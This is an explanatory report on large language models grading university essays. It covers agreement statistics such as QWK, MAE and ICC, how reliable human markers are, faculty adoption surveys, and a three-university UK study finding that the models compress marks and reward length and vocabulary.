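# Grading by large language models in higher education: accuracy, bias and student responses

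## What does a language model do when it grades a student's work?

Grading by large language models means using them to mark students' essays, exam answers and code, and to write comments on the work. A large language model (LLM, or "the model") is a general-purpose program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Universities began testing them as graders soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly hoping to save staff time or give students more comments than staff can write.

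Computers marked student work long before large language models (LLMs) did. Programming courses have used autograders for decades. These are conventional programs that mark code by running tests on it. An autograder can check whether a function returns the right answer but can't assess an argument about the causes of a war, whereas an LLM accepts any written work.

How much a language model's grading error matters depends first on what the mark is for. Summative work counts towards a result, so a wrong mark can change a student's degree. Formative work exists only to help the student improve, so a wrong mark gives bad guidance but does not affect the student's record.

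### One essay, from submission to mark

Suppose a psychology student submits a 1,500-word essay on whether sleep strengthens memory. To grade it with an LLM, someone first puts together a prompt, which is all the instructions and material sent to the model. The prompt normally contains the essay, the question the student was answering, a rubric (a written list of criteria with a description of each level of performance), and instructions on the marking scale and the form of the reply.

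Grading prompts vary a good deal in practice. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a British research team describes testing 27 versions on real undergraduate psychology essays. The most basic simply told the model to act as an experienced examiner at the student's university. The team varied three things: the rubric (none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full text), the information about the usual spread of marks (none, a description, or a description with a warning against bias), and the form of the grade (a single overall mark, a mark on each criterion followed by a synthesis, or a grade band and then a mark within it).

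The information about the spread of marks stands in for context that human markers pick up as they grade. An instructor halfway through fifty essays has a fair idea of what the class can do. A model that receives one essay per prompt has no others to compare it with, and it has no access to lectures or seminar discussions unless someone adds them to the prompt. Its marks tend to cluster near the middle of the scale, a pattern known as mark compression, and OpRaise included the information to counteract this.

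The model then generates its reply a fragment of a word at a time, at each step computing which fragments are likely to come next given the prompt and the reply so far. The mark is part of that text, with no separate scoring formula. The order of the reply can therefore matter. If the overall mark comes first, the model generates comments to follow a mark it has already given, whereas if the criteria come first, the total at least follows the assessment meant to support it. This difference is less clear in the many current models that generate working before the visible reply. Because the model generates the total as text, a careful set-up leaves the addition to ordinary software. The choice among likely fragments can also be random, so the same essay can get a different mark on a second run. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and OpRaise set it to zero.

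For the sleep essay, the model might give 64 for knowledge, 58 for argument, 66 for use of evidence and 60 for writing, with an overall mark of 62 and several paragraphs of comments. The comments will probably be long. In OpRaise's sample, human markers wrote an average of 100 to 200 words per essay, and the models wrote three to eight times as much. An instructor may then check the mark and can change it before it counts, which is called human review.

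This prompt contains no marked examples, an approach researchers call zero-shot grading. In few-shot grading, the instructor includes a few such examples, perhaps a weak, a middling and a strong essay, each with the mark a human gave it.

### Degree bands in the United Kingdom

Several of the main studies come from the UK, where 62 is a good mark. British universities mark undergraduate work from 0 to 100 and sort the marks into bands named after the degree classes. At most institutions, 70 and above is a First, 60 to 69 an Upper Second (written 2:1), 50 to 59 a Lower Second (2:2), 40 to 49 a Third, and anything lower a fail. A weighted average of these marks determines a student's degree class, and many graduate employers and master's programmes ask for a 2:1.

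Marks above 80 are rare in essay subjects, so most of the scale goes unused. An American reader who takes 70 for a mediocre score will misread British results and underrate the size of a five-mark error, which is half the width of a band. Two graders who give 68 and 71 disagree on the band, even though their marks are closer than those of two graders who give 61 and 69 and agree on it.

### Earlier essay scoring, and why the new kind spreads by itself

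Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s, when the American researcher Ellis Page built a program called Project Essay Grade. The best-known successor, e-rater, from the testing company Educational Testing Service, began scoring essays for the GMAT business-school admission test in 1999. Unlike LLMs, these early systems measured surface features of an essay, such as length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity and the rate of grammatical errors. Developers then fitted a formula to a large set of essays that humans had already marked, weighting the features to reproduce the human marks as closely as possible.

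The method needed many marked essays, often for each question. A public competition funded by the Hewlett Foundation in 2012 gave entrants nearly 13,000 hand-marked school essays for training, covering only eight questions. A testing company with a stable set of questions can collect that many, but a lecturer who sets a new question every year for a class of fifty cannot, so automated essay scoring stayed mostly in large-scale testing.

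Critics objected that such formulas rewarded the wrong things. Human readers tend to give higher marks to longer essays with rarer words, so a fitted formula gives weight to length and vocabulary, though neither is a reason for a good mark. Writers who know this can pad their essays to raise their scores. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, demonstrated the problem with a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense and earned high scores from a commercial system. The objection also applies to LLMs, since OpRaise found that their marks rose with length and range of vocabulary more than human marks did.

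An LLM doesn't need such a collection of essays. Its developer trained it on general text, and the rubric in the prompt replaces the thousands of marked scripts that older systems needed. An LLM can therefore grade a question that nobody has set before. To build an older system, an institution had to gather human marks, so it could hardly avoid finding out how well the system reproduced them. This was an unintended safeguard, and a lecturer with an LLM can skip it. The OpRaise team did compare its models with human markers. It used 153 of its 761 marked essays to choose the best prompt for each model, and it advises every university to run its own comparison before adopting a system.

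Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, describes how easily a single instructor can start using AI to grade. Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a London business school, imagines fifty economics essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each. A single pass comes to 85,000 words of reading and writing. Without any decision by the university, the instructor can paste the essays into a chatbot or press a button now built into course-management software.

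In many places, the university has not decided how lecturers should use AI or which tools they should use. Imperial College London strictly regulates students' use of AI, but *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) found no firm guidance on how far lecturers may use it in assessment, and practice varied between departments. In the *2023/24 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings* from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, 13% of staff had AI tools from their organisation and 24% used AI in their teaching. Some of the college staff in Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) worked with free tools and personal accounts. OpRaise, by contrast, considered only models that met the strictest privacy protections, because it was handling students' work.

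### How many staff grade with it

Far fewer staff use generative AI for grading than for other parts of teaching. The clearest US figures come from *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of 1,057 faculty members by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in October and November 2025. Two per cent used generative AI "a lot" to grade student work and 9% "a little". For feedback on papers and projects, the shares were 5% and 14%. The sample was not scientific, and the center warns against generalising from it to all faculty. Seventy-one per cent of respondents called it cheating for a faculty member to grade essays with generative AI and 10% called it legitimate, so some who do it may well not have reported it.

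The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada surveyed its faculty between 17 February and 9 March 2026. Of the 489 who answered the question about teaching, 288 used generative AI for some teaching task. UBC reports that 7% of those users graded with it, 18% drafted feedback with it and 59% created course materials with it. Among all 489, about 4% graded with it and about 11% drafted feedback with it.

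A much larger survey, Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), covered 35 countries and included 18,114 faculty members. It found that 77% of faculty use AI in teaching, up from 61% a year earlier. Among the 8,956 users who said what they used it for, feedback on student work came last of the seven leading uses, at 6%, and grading was not among the seven. The three surveys differ too much in wording and sampling to average, but all show heavy use in preparation and light use in assessment.

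There is no equally specific figure for the UK. The latest staff figure, from Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings*, covers teaching as a whole. It shows that 37% of 1,765 staff at 22 organisations had incorporated AI tools into their teaching between October 2024 and June 2025. Jisc has since closed the survey programme, and according to *A decade of digital insights*, the final reports, for 2025/26, cover students and learners.

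Workload seems to explain a good part of the use of AI for grading. In April 2026, the American Association of University Professors asked more than 200 faculty members open-ended questions. Whitford (2026), in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*, reports that several used AI to make up for the loss of graders and teaching assistants (TAs), the students or junior teachers whom universities employ to grade and support courses. One science and engineering respondent listed grading papers among the tasks they gave to AI. Open-ended answers like these give reasons but no percentages.

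### Three roles, and how accurate each needs the machine to be

An instructor who says that AI "helps with the marking" might mean several different arrangements. OpRaise distinguishes three, and suggests that how closely a university should require machine marks to match human marks may depend on which arrangement it has in mind.

In the first, the model serves as a check on a human marker. Both mark the same essay independently, and if their marks differ widely, a person looks at the essay again. The human mark stands unless a person changes it, so a model error usually either wastes some reading time or misses a human mistake that would have gone unnoticed without the model. A fairly rough grader could be useful here if it flagged the right essays and not too many of them. Mark compression is still a problem, because a model that pulls strong and weak work towards the middle will flag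 excellent and failing essays that the human marked correctly.

As a marking assistant, the model sorts submissions by likely quality or by uncertainty, so that an instructor can take the difficult ones first, or it expands an instructor's brief notes into fuller feedback. A person still awards each mark. The model can be less accurate in this role only if that person examines the work properly, but the purpose of an assistant is to let them examine it less. According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, some reviewers in a Jisc marking pilot did not check the output thoroughly, which Jisc traced to the pilot's aim of reducing workload. Staff who must check everything closely save little work, and the more they rely on the assistant, the closer its accuracy has to come to what the third role requires.

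In the third role, the model is the primary marker. It marks everyone's work, and a person reviews a sample or the distribution of marks. If an instructor re-marks 20 essays out of 200, the other 180 keep the model's marks. Good average accuracy is not enough in that case, because a student whose essay is marked too low can miss a First even if the errors average out across the class. According to ai@cam, the Cambridge programme behind the project, the model and human markers chose the same band for 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university, and OpRaise considered this too low for any of the three roles.

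Some staff may already be close to the third arrangement without having chosen it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that educators who grade with the model often automate a large part of the task (Connecticut Public, 2025). Yet the 22 faculty members surveyed by Anthropic and Northeastern University rated grading as the task at which Claude was least effective. It is unclear whether any of Claude's assessments counted towards students' grades. OpRaise's primary-marker role also includes formative feedback, where a poor mark can mislead students but cannot lower their degree result.

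## How is agreement measured, and how far do instructors agree with one another?

Agreement between graders is commonly measured with eight statistics. One is band agreement, which OpRaise found too low for any of the three roles. Two graders who look equally good on one statistic can look very different on another, and studies that report different statistics are hard to compare. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought together 65 studies, of which 38 gave a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), 22 gave only a correlation and five gave neither. Li and colleagues did not attempt an overall average.

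### Five essays and two graders

Suppose an instructor gives five essays 45, 55, 62, 65 and 75. Grader A gives every essay 62. Grader B marks each essay 8 points lower than the instructor.

Exact agreement is the share of essays that receive the same mark from both graders. Grader A matches the instructor on one of the five essays and Grader B on none. Two markers seldom give exactly the same mark on a 100-point scale, so researchers also count agreement within a margin. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on OpRaise's essays, uses a margin of three marks. Grader A comes within three marks of the instructor on two essays (the 62 and the 65) and Grader B on none. Band agreement is the share of essays that both graders place in the same degree band. Grader A agrees with the instructor's band on two of the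 five essays. Grader B agrees on none, since it puts every essay in a different band, such as giving the Third a fail and the First a 2:1.

Grader A scores better on all three statistics, although its marks contain no information about which essay is better. A grader can do well on them just by giving the most common marks. In a class where 60% of essays earn a 2:1, a grader that always gives 62 has a band agreement of 60%, near the top of OpRaise's range of 35% to 63%. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe how two judges can agree on 96% of their ratings while the correlation between those ratings is only 0.39. Agreement within a margin is also easier to reach on a short scale. On a four-point scale, a margin of one point covers at least half of the possible marks.

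Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the two marks, regardless of which is higher. Grader A is off by 17, 7, 0, 3 and 13 points, so its MAE is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. Grader B is off by 8 points every time, so its MAE is also 8. MAE alone gives an instructor no reason to prefer either grader.

Signed error is the machine mark minus the human mark, averaged over the essays, so it keeps the direction of the difference. For Grader A this is (17 + 7 + 0 − 3 − 13) ÷ 5 = +1.6, and for Grader B it is −8. Grader A looks almost unbiased only because it marks the weak essays higher than the human did and the strong ones lower, and these errors cancel. This is an extreme case of mark compression, which the average doesn't show. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, a guide written for exam boards, recommends plotting each difference against the senior examiner's mark, where compression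 appears as a downward slope.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares the order in which two graders place the essays. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order). Grader B scores 1. Grader A gave every essay the same mark, so the statistic is undefined. Rank correlation ignores severity and scale use, so a grader who gave the five essays 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65 would also score 1. Pearson's correlation, which uses the marks instead of the ranks, also ignores a constant difference between graders.

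Two sets of marks can therefore correlate highly and still differ considerably. Bramley gives an example in which marks for a 20-mark essay correlate at 0.90 with the senior examiner's, although several differ by three marks or more. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between AI and official total scores in their first round of grading. On individual question parts, the AI and official scores matched exactly only 63% of the time, which rose to 70% after the team revised its instructions.

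### Statistics that combine order and distance

QWK is the most common single measure in this research because it takes account of both chance and the size of each disagreement. With D for the observed disagreement and C for the disagreement that chance would produce, the formula is:

**QWK = 1 − D ÷ C**

D is the average squared difference between the two marks for the same essay. Squaring makes a 10-point difference count a hundred times as much as a 1-point difference. C is the average squared difference when each of the instructor's marks is paired with each of the grader's, which is the disagreement expected if the grader assigned the same marks to the essays at random. A QWK of 1 means identical marks, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

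A quicker way to calculate C is to add the variance of the instructor's marks, the variance of the grader's marks, and the square of the difference between the two average marks. The instructor's marks average 60.4 and have a variance of 100.64.

For Grader A, D is (17² + 7² + 0² + 3² + 13²) ÷ 5 = 516 ÷ 5 = 103.2. Its marks never vary, so C is 100.64 + 0 + 1.6² = 103.2. D and C are equal, so the QWK is 0.

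For Grader B, D is 8² = 64. Grader B's marks vary exactly as much as the instructor's, so C is 100.64 + 100.64 + 8² = 265.28. The QWK is 1 − 64 ÷ 265.28, or about 0.76.

Adding 8 points to each of Grader B's marks reproduces the instructor's marks exactly, so D falls to 0 and the QWK rises to 1. No such correction exists for Grader A. Subtracting its average error of 1.6 points leaves the QWK at 0 and raises the MAE slightly, to 8.32. Grader B is therefore more useful, provided that there are enough instructor-marked essays to reveal the 8-point gap and the gap stays the same for new essays. Without the correction, Grader B would put every student in the wrong band, yet on the verbal scale that Li and colleagues use, a QWK between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "good" agreement.

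QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread. If the instructor had given 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66, and Grader B had again marked each essay 8 points lower, D would still be 64 but C would be only 8 + 8 + 64 = 80. The QWK would drop from 0.76 to 0.20, although the errors would be the same size. The spread of marks differs between universities. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the human marks was 6.8 at Nottingham and 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan. Bramley objects to kappa statistics on more basic grounds, because trained examiners undoubtedly do better than chance and an exam board needs to know how far they fall short of perfect agreement.

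The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between pieces of work rather than between graders. It has several versions. For Grader B, the consistency version gives 1 because it ignores a constant difference between graders, while the absolute-agreement version gives 0.80 because it counts that difference as error. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless its version is reported. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the absolute-agreement version and compares each model with the average of several human scores. Averaging removes some of the humans' random error, so the result will tend to be higher than an ICC against one person's marks.

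| Measure | Grader A (always 62) | Grader B (8 points low) | Grader B after adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agreement within 3 marks | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Band agreement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MAE | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Signed error | +1.6 | −8 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
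| ICC, consistency | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### How far human markers agree

Interpreting any of these figures requires knowing how far human markers agree, and the main studies of British degree work are decades old. Dracup (1997) compared first and second markers on a psychology degree. Meadows and Billington report that the correlations between them ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. The correlations varied more across optional units, which had fewer students, and some were not statistically significant.

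Laming (1990) studied pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks. Researchers, including Corsi and colleagues, usually quote correlations of 0.47 to 0.72, which come from one of the two years Laming examined. In the other year the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that the marks were not precise enough to support the degree classes students received. A language model whose marks correlated at 0.40 with an examiner's would show less agreement than every pair in the better year and more than every pair in the worse one.

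In a study by Newstead and Dennis (1994), 14 experienced psychology examiners, all of whom also checked standards at other universities as external examiners, marked the same six undergraduate scripts. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) reports the most extreme result, an essay that received 85 from one examiner and 50 from another. On the British scale, 85 is an outstanding First and 50 is the lowest mark in the 2:2 band.

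Vague criteria are one reason for such gaps. Bloxham and colleagues (2016, cited in Corsi and colleagues) found that experienced assessors interpret and apply the same criteria differently, even within one department. If a rubric asks for "critical analysis", for example, one marker may look for objections to a theory while another looks for weaknesses in the experiments. Both are following the rubric, so telling them to follow it more carefully would not bring their marks together.

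Markers agree much more when answers are either right or wrong. Meadows and Billington review studies from the 1970s that found correlations of 0.9 or above between markers in physics and electronic engineering. At the Open University, markers agreed most in mathematics and least in the arts, social sciences and education, and essay questions were the least reliable kind in every subject.

Recent university data are scarcer, partly because few departments have two people mark the same work independently and keep both marks. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) covers 631 German-language answers to tasks in economics and medical education, each rated by two to five people. The raters reached acceptable agreement on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. This result is not directly comparable with Dracup's, because the raters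 judged narrow criteria separately, and disagreements on those can partly cancel out in a total mark.

The largest recent set of double marks comes from schools. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) covers 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The QWK between them was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English Language, though the English figure comes from only eight questions. The subjects fall in the same order as in the older university studies.

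In most of these studies, markers worked separately. In ordinary second marking at a university, the second marker can often see the first mark, and the two may discuss the essay before agreeing a final mark. Departmental records can therefore show much closer agreement than independent marking would.

### One human mark as the yardstick

Most studies of machine grading have one human mark per essay. Corsi and colleagues, for example, compared the models' marks with the single moderated mark that the university had on record for each essay. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in exams, treats such a mark as X = T + E, where X is the mark the student received, T is the "true" mark (here, the average that many comparable markers would give), and E is the error due to the particular marker and day.

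If an essay's true mark is 62 but its marker gave it 58, a machine that gives 62 is counted as four points off, while one that gives 58 is counted as exactly right. Over a whole class, such marking errors limit how closely any grader can agree with the marker. If markers are equally good and their errors are independent, as the theory assumes, the highest correlation a grader can reach with either of two markers is the square root of the correlation between them. Where two markers correlate at 0.47, the bottom of Dracup's range, even a grader that gave every essay its true mark would correlate at only about 0.69 with either of them. Where they correlate at 0.72, the top of Laming's better year, the limit is about 0.85.

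This explains an odd result in the GCSE data. Fox and colleagues, who work for Medly AI, which sells automated marking, found that the best model in each subject agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. In English the model's average QWK was 0.75, against 0.65 between the examiners. Random error in both examiners' marks lowers their agreement with each other. Replacing one examiner with a model removes that examiner's error but adds any error of the model's own, so agreement can rise if the model's marks vary less around the average examiner's mark than an individual examiner's do. The model's marks can still be wrong wherever the average examiner is wrong.

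Averaging several people's marks gives a better standard for comparison. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), from the exams regulator Ofqual, describes an experiment in which four teachers marked essay answers from 290 school biology scripts. The correlation between individual teachers averaged 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged the marks in pairs. But a second marker does not always help in practice. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), an opinion piece from SEDA, a British association for staff who develop university teaching, recounts studies that a president of the British Psychological Society ran on his own degree programme, where adding second markers made things worse.

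Noise in human marks can also look like mark compression. The essays an instructor marks highest include more than their share that were marked too high by chance. If two markers correlate at 0.7, the essays that one of them puts 10 points above the class average will have true marks averaging only about 7 points above it. A perfect grader would then seem to undermark those essays by about three points, and to overmark essays 10 points below the average by the same amount. Pathak and colleagues give a related warning against reading much into the slope of a plot of differences, because the human mark is itself part of the difference. Comparing the spread of the marks is a useful check. In this example, a perfect grader's marks would have about 84% of the standard deviation of the human marks, so a machine with a much narrower spread really is compressing them.

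Errors that markers share raise measured agreement. If instructors tend to overrate fluent prose, a machine that does the same will agree with them better than one that doesn't. Classical test theory offers no way to detect such errors, because it counts an error that every marker makes as part of the true mark. Shared errors also affect tests of whether a machine can replace a human marker. In Baumartz and colleagues' study, replacing one human rater with the best-performing combination of model and prompt maintained or improved the group's agreement on 91 of the 103 criteria. That is easy to achieve where the raters hardly agreed to begin with. Where most of them misread a criterion in the same way, a model that applied it correctly would lower the group's agreement and fail the test.

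Much of the error in human marking can cancel out when a university combines marks from different people into a degree result. When Dracup averaged the marks across all units, which different people had marked, the correlation between first and second markers was 0.93, and most students' overall results were probably within two per cent of their true scores. If a single model marked every unit and gave strong work too low a mark each time, the same students would lose marks in every unit, and averaging would not correct this. The unreliability of human marking is sometimes offered as a reason to accept similar errors from a machine, but that argument overlooks this difference.

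### Why a consistent grader can still be wrong

Researchers often run a model several times on the same essay and report how closely the marks match, which measures the model's consistency but not its agreement with instructors. Grader A, which gives every essay 62, would be perfectly consistent and still have a QWK of 0 against the instructor.

Examiners argued about agreement between markers long before language models existed, as Brooks recounts. Wiseman (1949) proposed having four people mark each school essay and adding up their marks. He chose markers for self-consistency, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 between their first and second marks for the same work, and did not expect them to agree with one another. Cox (1967) objected that this was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner (1969) replied that the objection held only where each marker was highly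 self-consistent but agreed poorly with the others. The total would then express "an agreement to disagree" and have little to do with the merits of the essays. Where the markers did broadly agree, adding more of them made the total a better measure of their shared judgement.

Averaging five runs of one model reduces the random variation between runs but not any error that the model makes on every run, so the runs do not count as separate markers in Pilliner's sense. Human markers are not very consistent with themselves either. When the same readers at California State University rescored a set of essays a year later on a six-point scale, they gave the same score only 20% of the time, according to a 1984 study that Meadows and Billington cite. A model could easily be more consistent than that and still rank students in the wrong order.

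## How closely do machine marks match instructors' marks on essays?

Published results range from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. Among the studies that reported a QWK, Li and colleagues found values from 0.00, for GPT-4 on an English placement test, to 0.97. Most exceeded 0.30, but many fell below 0.70, which researchers at Educational Testing Service give as the preferred level of agreement between an automated scorer and a human. Studies that reported only a correlation found values from 0.05 to 0.91.

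*Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment* (Emirtekin, 2025), a review of 49 studies published between 2018 and October 2024, gives a more favourable account. Of the 15 studies it classified by QWK, six scored above 0.80, five between 0.61 and 0.80, and three between 0.41 and 0.60. Later papers, including *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), give the review's range of QWKs as 0.45 to 0.99, but only the 0.99 is a QWK, and it is for short answers in medical exams. The 0.45 is an ICC from a comparison of GPT-4 with one experienced essay marker.

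Many of the studies in Emirtekin's review used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it by training it further on answers that humans had already marked. A fine-tuned system needs marked work, as e-rater did, so its results are a poor guide to what a lecturer will get from a chatbot and a rubric. Li and colleagues left BERT out of their synthesis and covered only models that generate text.

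### Why the figures vary so much

QWKs within a single study can cover much of the range. Li and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), whose QWKs ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. A paper that reports only its best combination will appear to show much closer agreement than one that reports an average. Li and colleagues think computer scientists are more likely to report their best result, while education researchers are more likely to report all of them.

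*Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2026) reviewed 42 studies, two-thirds of them from higher education. The models graded worse than humans in 11 of the studies and about as well in 12. They did best on short, clearly defined answers and worse on long essays and work that calls for subjective judgement.

Much of the research uses public collections of essays instead of real coursework. The most common is ASAP, a set of school essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition, which 11 of Emirtekin's 49 studies used. Li and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be higher on ASAP and on TOEFL11, a set of essays from an English-language test, than on smaller sets of classroom writing. According to Corsi and colleagues, *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 46 studies, found the same pattern.

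No review has tested why, but several explanations are likely. Several people scored each ASAP essay, which makes the human scores less noisy. Pupils in three school years wrote the essays, so quality probably varies more than it does among students admitted to the same degree, and a wider spread raises QWK. Researchers also have thousands of marked essays per collection for fine-tuning a model or refining a prompt. And because the essays and their scores have been online for years, newer models may have been trained on some of them.

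Above all, these collections test how well someone writes, whereas a university essay also tests knowledge of a subject. Of the 65 studies in Li and colleagues' synthesis, 55 concerned language learning and only seven concerned essays in a subject. The highest correlation they recorded, 0.91, did come from subject work, but from secondary-school pupils' answers to physics questions, where much of an answer is either right or wrong.

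Agreement can also be low on public essay collections. In a 2023 study by Mizumoto and Eguchi, cited by Corsi and colleagues, a GPT model grading TOEFL11 essays zero-shot reached a QWK of only 0.39. Adding hand-built measures of the language in each essay raised it to 0.62. AlGhamdi reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models ranked 4,315 ASAP essays in much the same order as human raters but gave them lower scores.

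### Three British universities, 761 assignments

The most thorough test on real university work is the OpRaise study, which Corsi and colleagues published in October 2026. Psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan volunteered assignments that had already counted towards their degrees. After excluding short-form items, the team had 761 assignments, with average lengths of 1,325 to 1,730 words depending on the university. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, and those from the other two universities were coursework, including essays, research reports, case studies and reflective pieces.

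OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked every assignment zero-shot in March 2026. The results below come from the 608 assignments not used to choose the prompts. Google's larger models than Gemini 3 Flash had usage limits that made it impractical to mark so many assignments.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
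| QWK, GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| QWK, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| QWK, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| QWK, average of the three models' marks | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Same degree band (range across models) | 55–62% | 48–57% | 34–37% |
| Within 3 marks (range across models) | 38–49% | 37–45% | 26–29% |
| MAE (range across models) | 5.0–6.3 | 5.1–5.9 | 8.3–8.6 |
| Signed error (range across models) | −4.2 to −1.1 | −3.7 to −0.8 | −3.4 to −1.8 |

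Averaging the three models' marks gave the highest QWK at each university, but the gain over the best single model was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a trial at Cambridge would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for Manchester.

The band figures look worse when compared with giving every assignment a 2:1. At Cambridge, that would have produced the right band for 53% of the test assignments, against 55% to 62% for the models. At Manchester Metropolitan, it would have been right for 36%, and the models did no better, at 34% to 37%.

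The models' marks carried some information about which work was better. At Cambridge the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's marks and the human marks was 0.67. That is within the range Dracup found between human markers, and close to the highest value any grader could reach if Cambridge's markers agreed no better than the bottom of that range. The best rank correlations elsewhere were 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, just below Dracup's lowest figure for compulsory units. The team had only one moderated mark for each assignment, so it could not check how well markers at these three universities agree.

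The same models did much worse at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, partly because Manchester Metropolitan had more Firsts and more weak work, which the models mark badly everywhere. But Corsi and colleagues estimated that if the two universities had had the same mix of marks, the 3.1-point gap in average error would have shrunk by only 0.4 points. Most of the gap appeared among assignments in the same band. For work that humans had marked in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan.

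That difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing, local marking habits or noisier human marks, and the study cannot separate these causes. Within a university, the type of assignment, such as an essay or a research report, did not predict the size of the error.

The choice of statistic can greatly affect how closely machine marks appear to match instructors' marks. The average error at Nottingham was about the same as at Cambridge, a little over five points, but QWK was 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.62 at Cambridge. Nottingham's marks were the most tightly bunched of the three, which lowers QWK.

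### Too high at the bottom, too low at the top

All three models marked within a narrower range than the human markers at all three universities. The models' average mark was about 61, and their errors were larger the further the human mark was from it. On average, the models marked assignments 11.6 points too high when the human mark was below 50, and 2.9 points too high when it was in the 50s. They marked assignments 1.7 points too low when the human mark was 60 to 64, 3.9 points too low when it was 65 to 69, and 11.9 points too low when it was a First.

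With errors of that size, an assignment that a human marked at 45 would get about 57 from the machine, moving from a Third to a 2:2, and one marked at 74 would get about 62, dropping from a First to a 2:1. A 10-point difference between two assignments in the human marks shrank to 2.5 or 3 points in the machine's. The errors on Firsts were largest at Manchester Metropolitan, where 26% of the test assignments were Firsts and the models marked them 13.8 points too low on average.

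Random error in the human marks would make even a perfect grader appear to shrink the differences between essays somewhat. But noise alone would shrink a 10-point difference to 3 points only if two markers' marks correlated at about 0.3. Laming found correlations that low in the worse of the two years in that study, but Dracup found none below 0.47 in compulsory units.

The spread of the marks supports the same conclusion, though not for every model. At Cambridge, the standard deviation of Gemini's marks was 46% of that of the human marks, much lower than noise would produce even at the bottom of Dracup's range. At Nottingham, the figure for Claude's marks was 83%, about what a perfect grader would show if the markers correlated at 0.7. So the compression is real but varies in strength, and the 12-point errors at the two ends somewhat overstate it.

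Corsi and colleagues could not remove the problem by warning the models about it in the prompt, averaging the models' marks or rescaling the marks afterwards. An instructor who looks only at the class average would not notice it. When the three models' marks were averaged, the signed error across each university's test assignments was between −2.5 and −2.7 points, which looks like slightly strict marking.

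### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

Corsi and colleagues examined whether the models reward the same qualities as human markers. They measured 33 surface features of every assignment, including its length, the variety and rarity of its words, the complexity of its sentences and the number of errors. Because many of these features are correlated, the team condensed them into six components and tested how well the components predicted each mark.

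The six components and the student's university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging three models' marks makes any pattern they share clearer, so it is fairer to compare the human marks with each model's marks separately. For single models, the figure was between 32% and 36.5%. Human marks also contain random error that no feature of a text could predict, but even if half of their variation were random, the components and the university would explain only about 22% of the rest.

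Human and machine markers both gave higher marks to longer and more information-dense assignments and to work with a richer vocabulary, though to different degrees. Each one-unit increase in the length component raised human marks by 0.98 points and machine marks by 0.84, but machine marks vary so little that length accounts for much more of their variation. The one clear exception was sentence complexity, which raised machine marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks.

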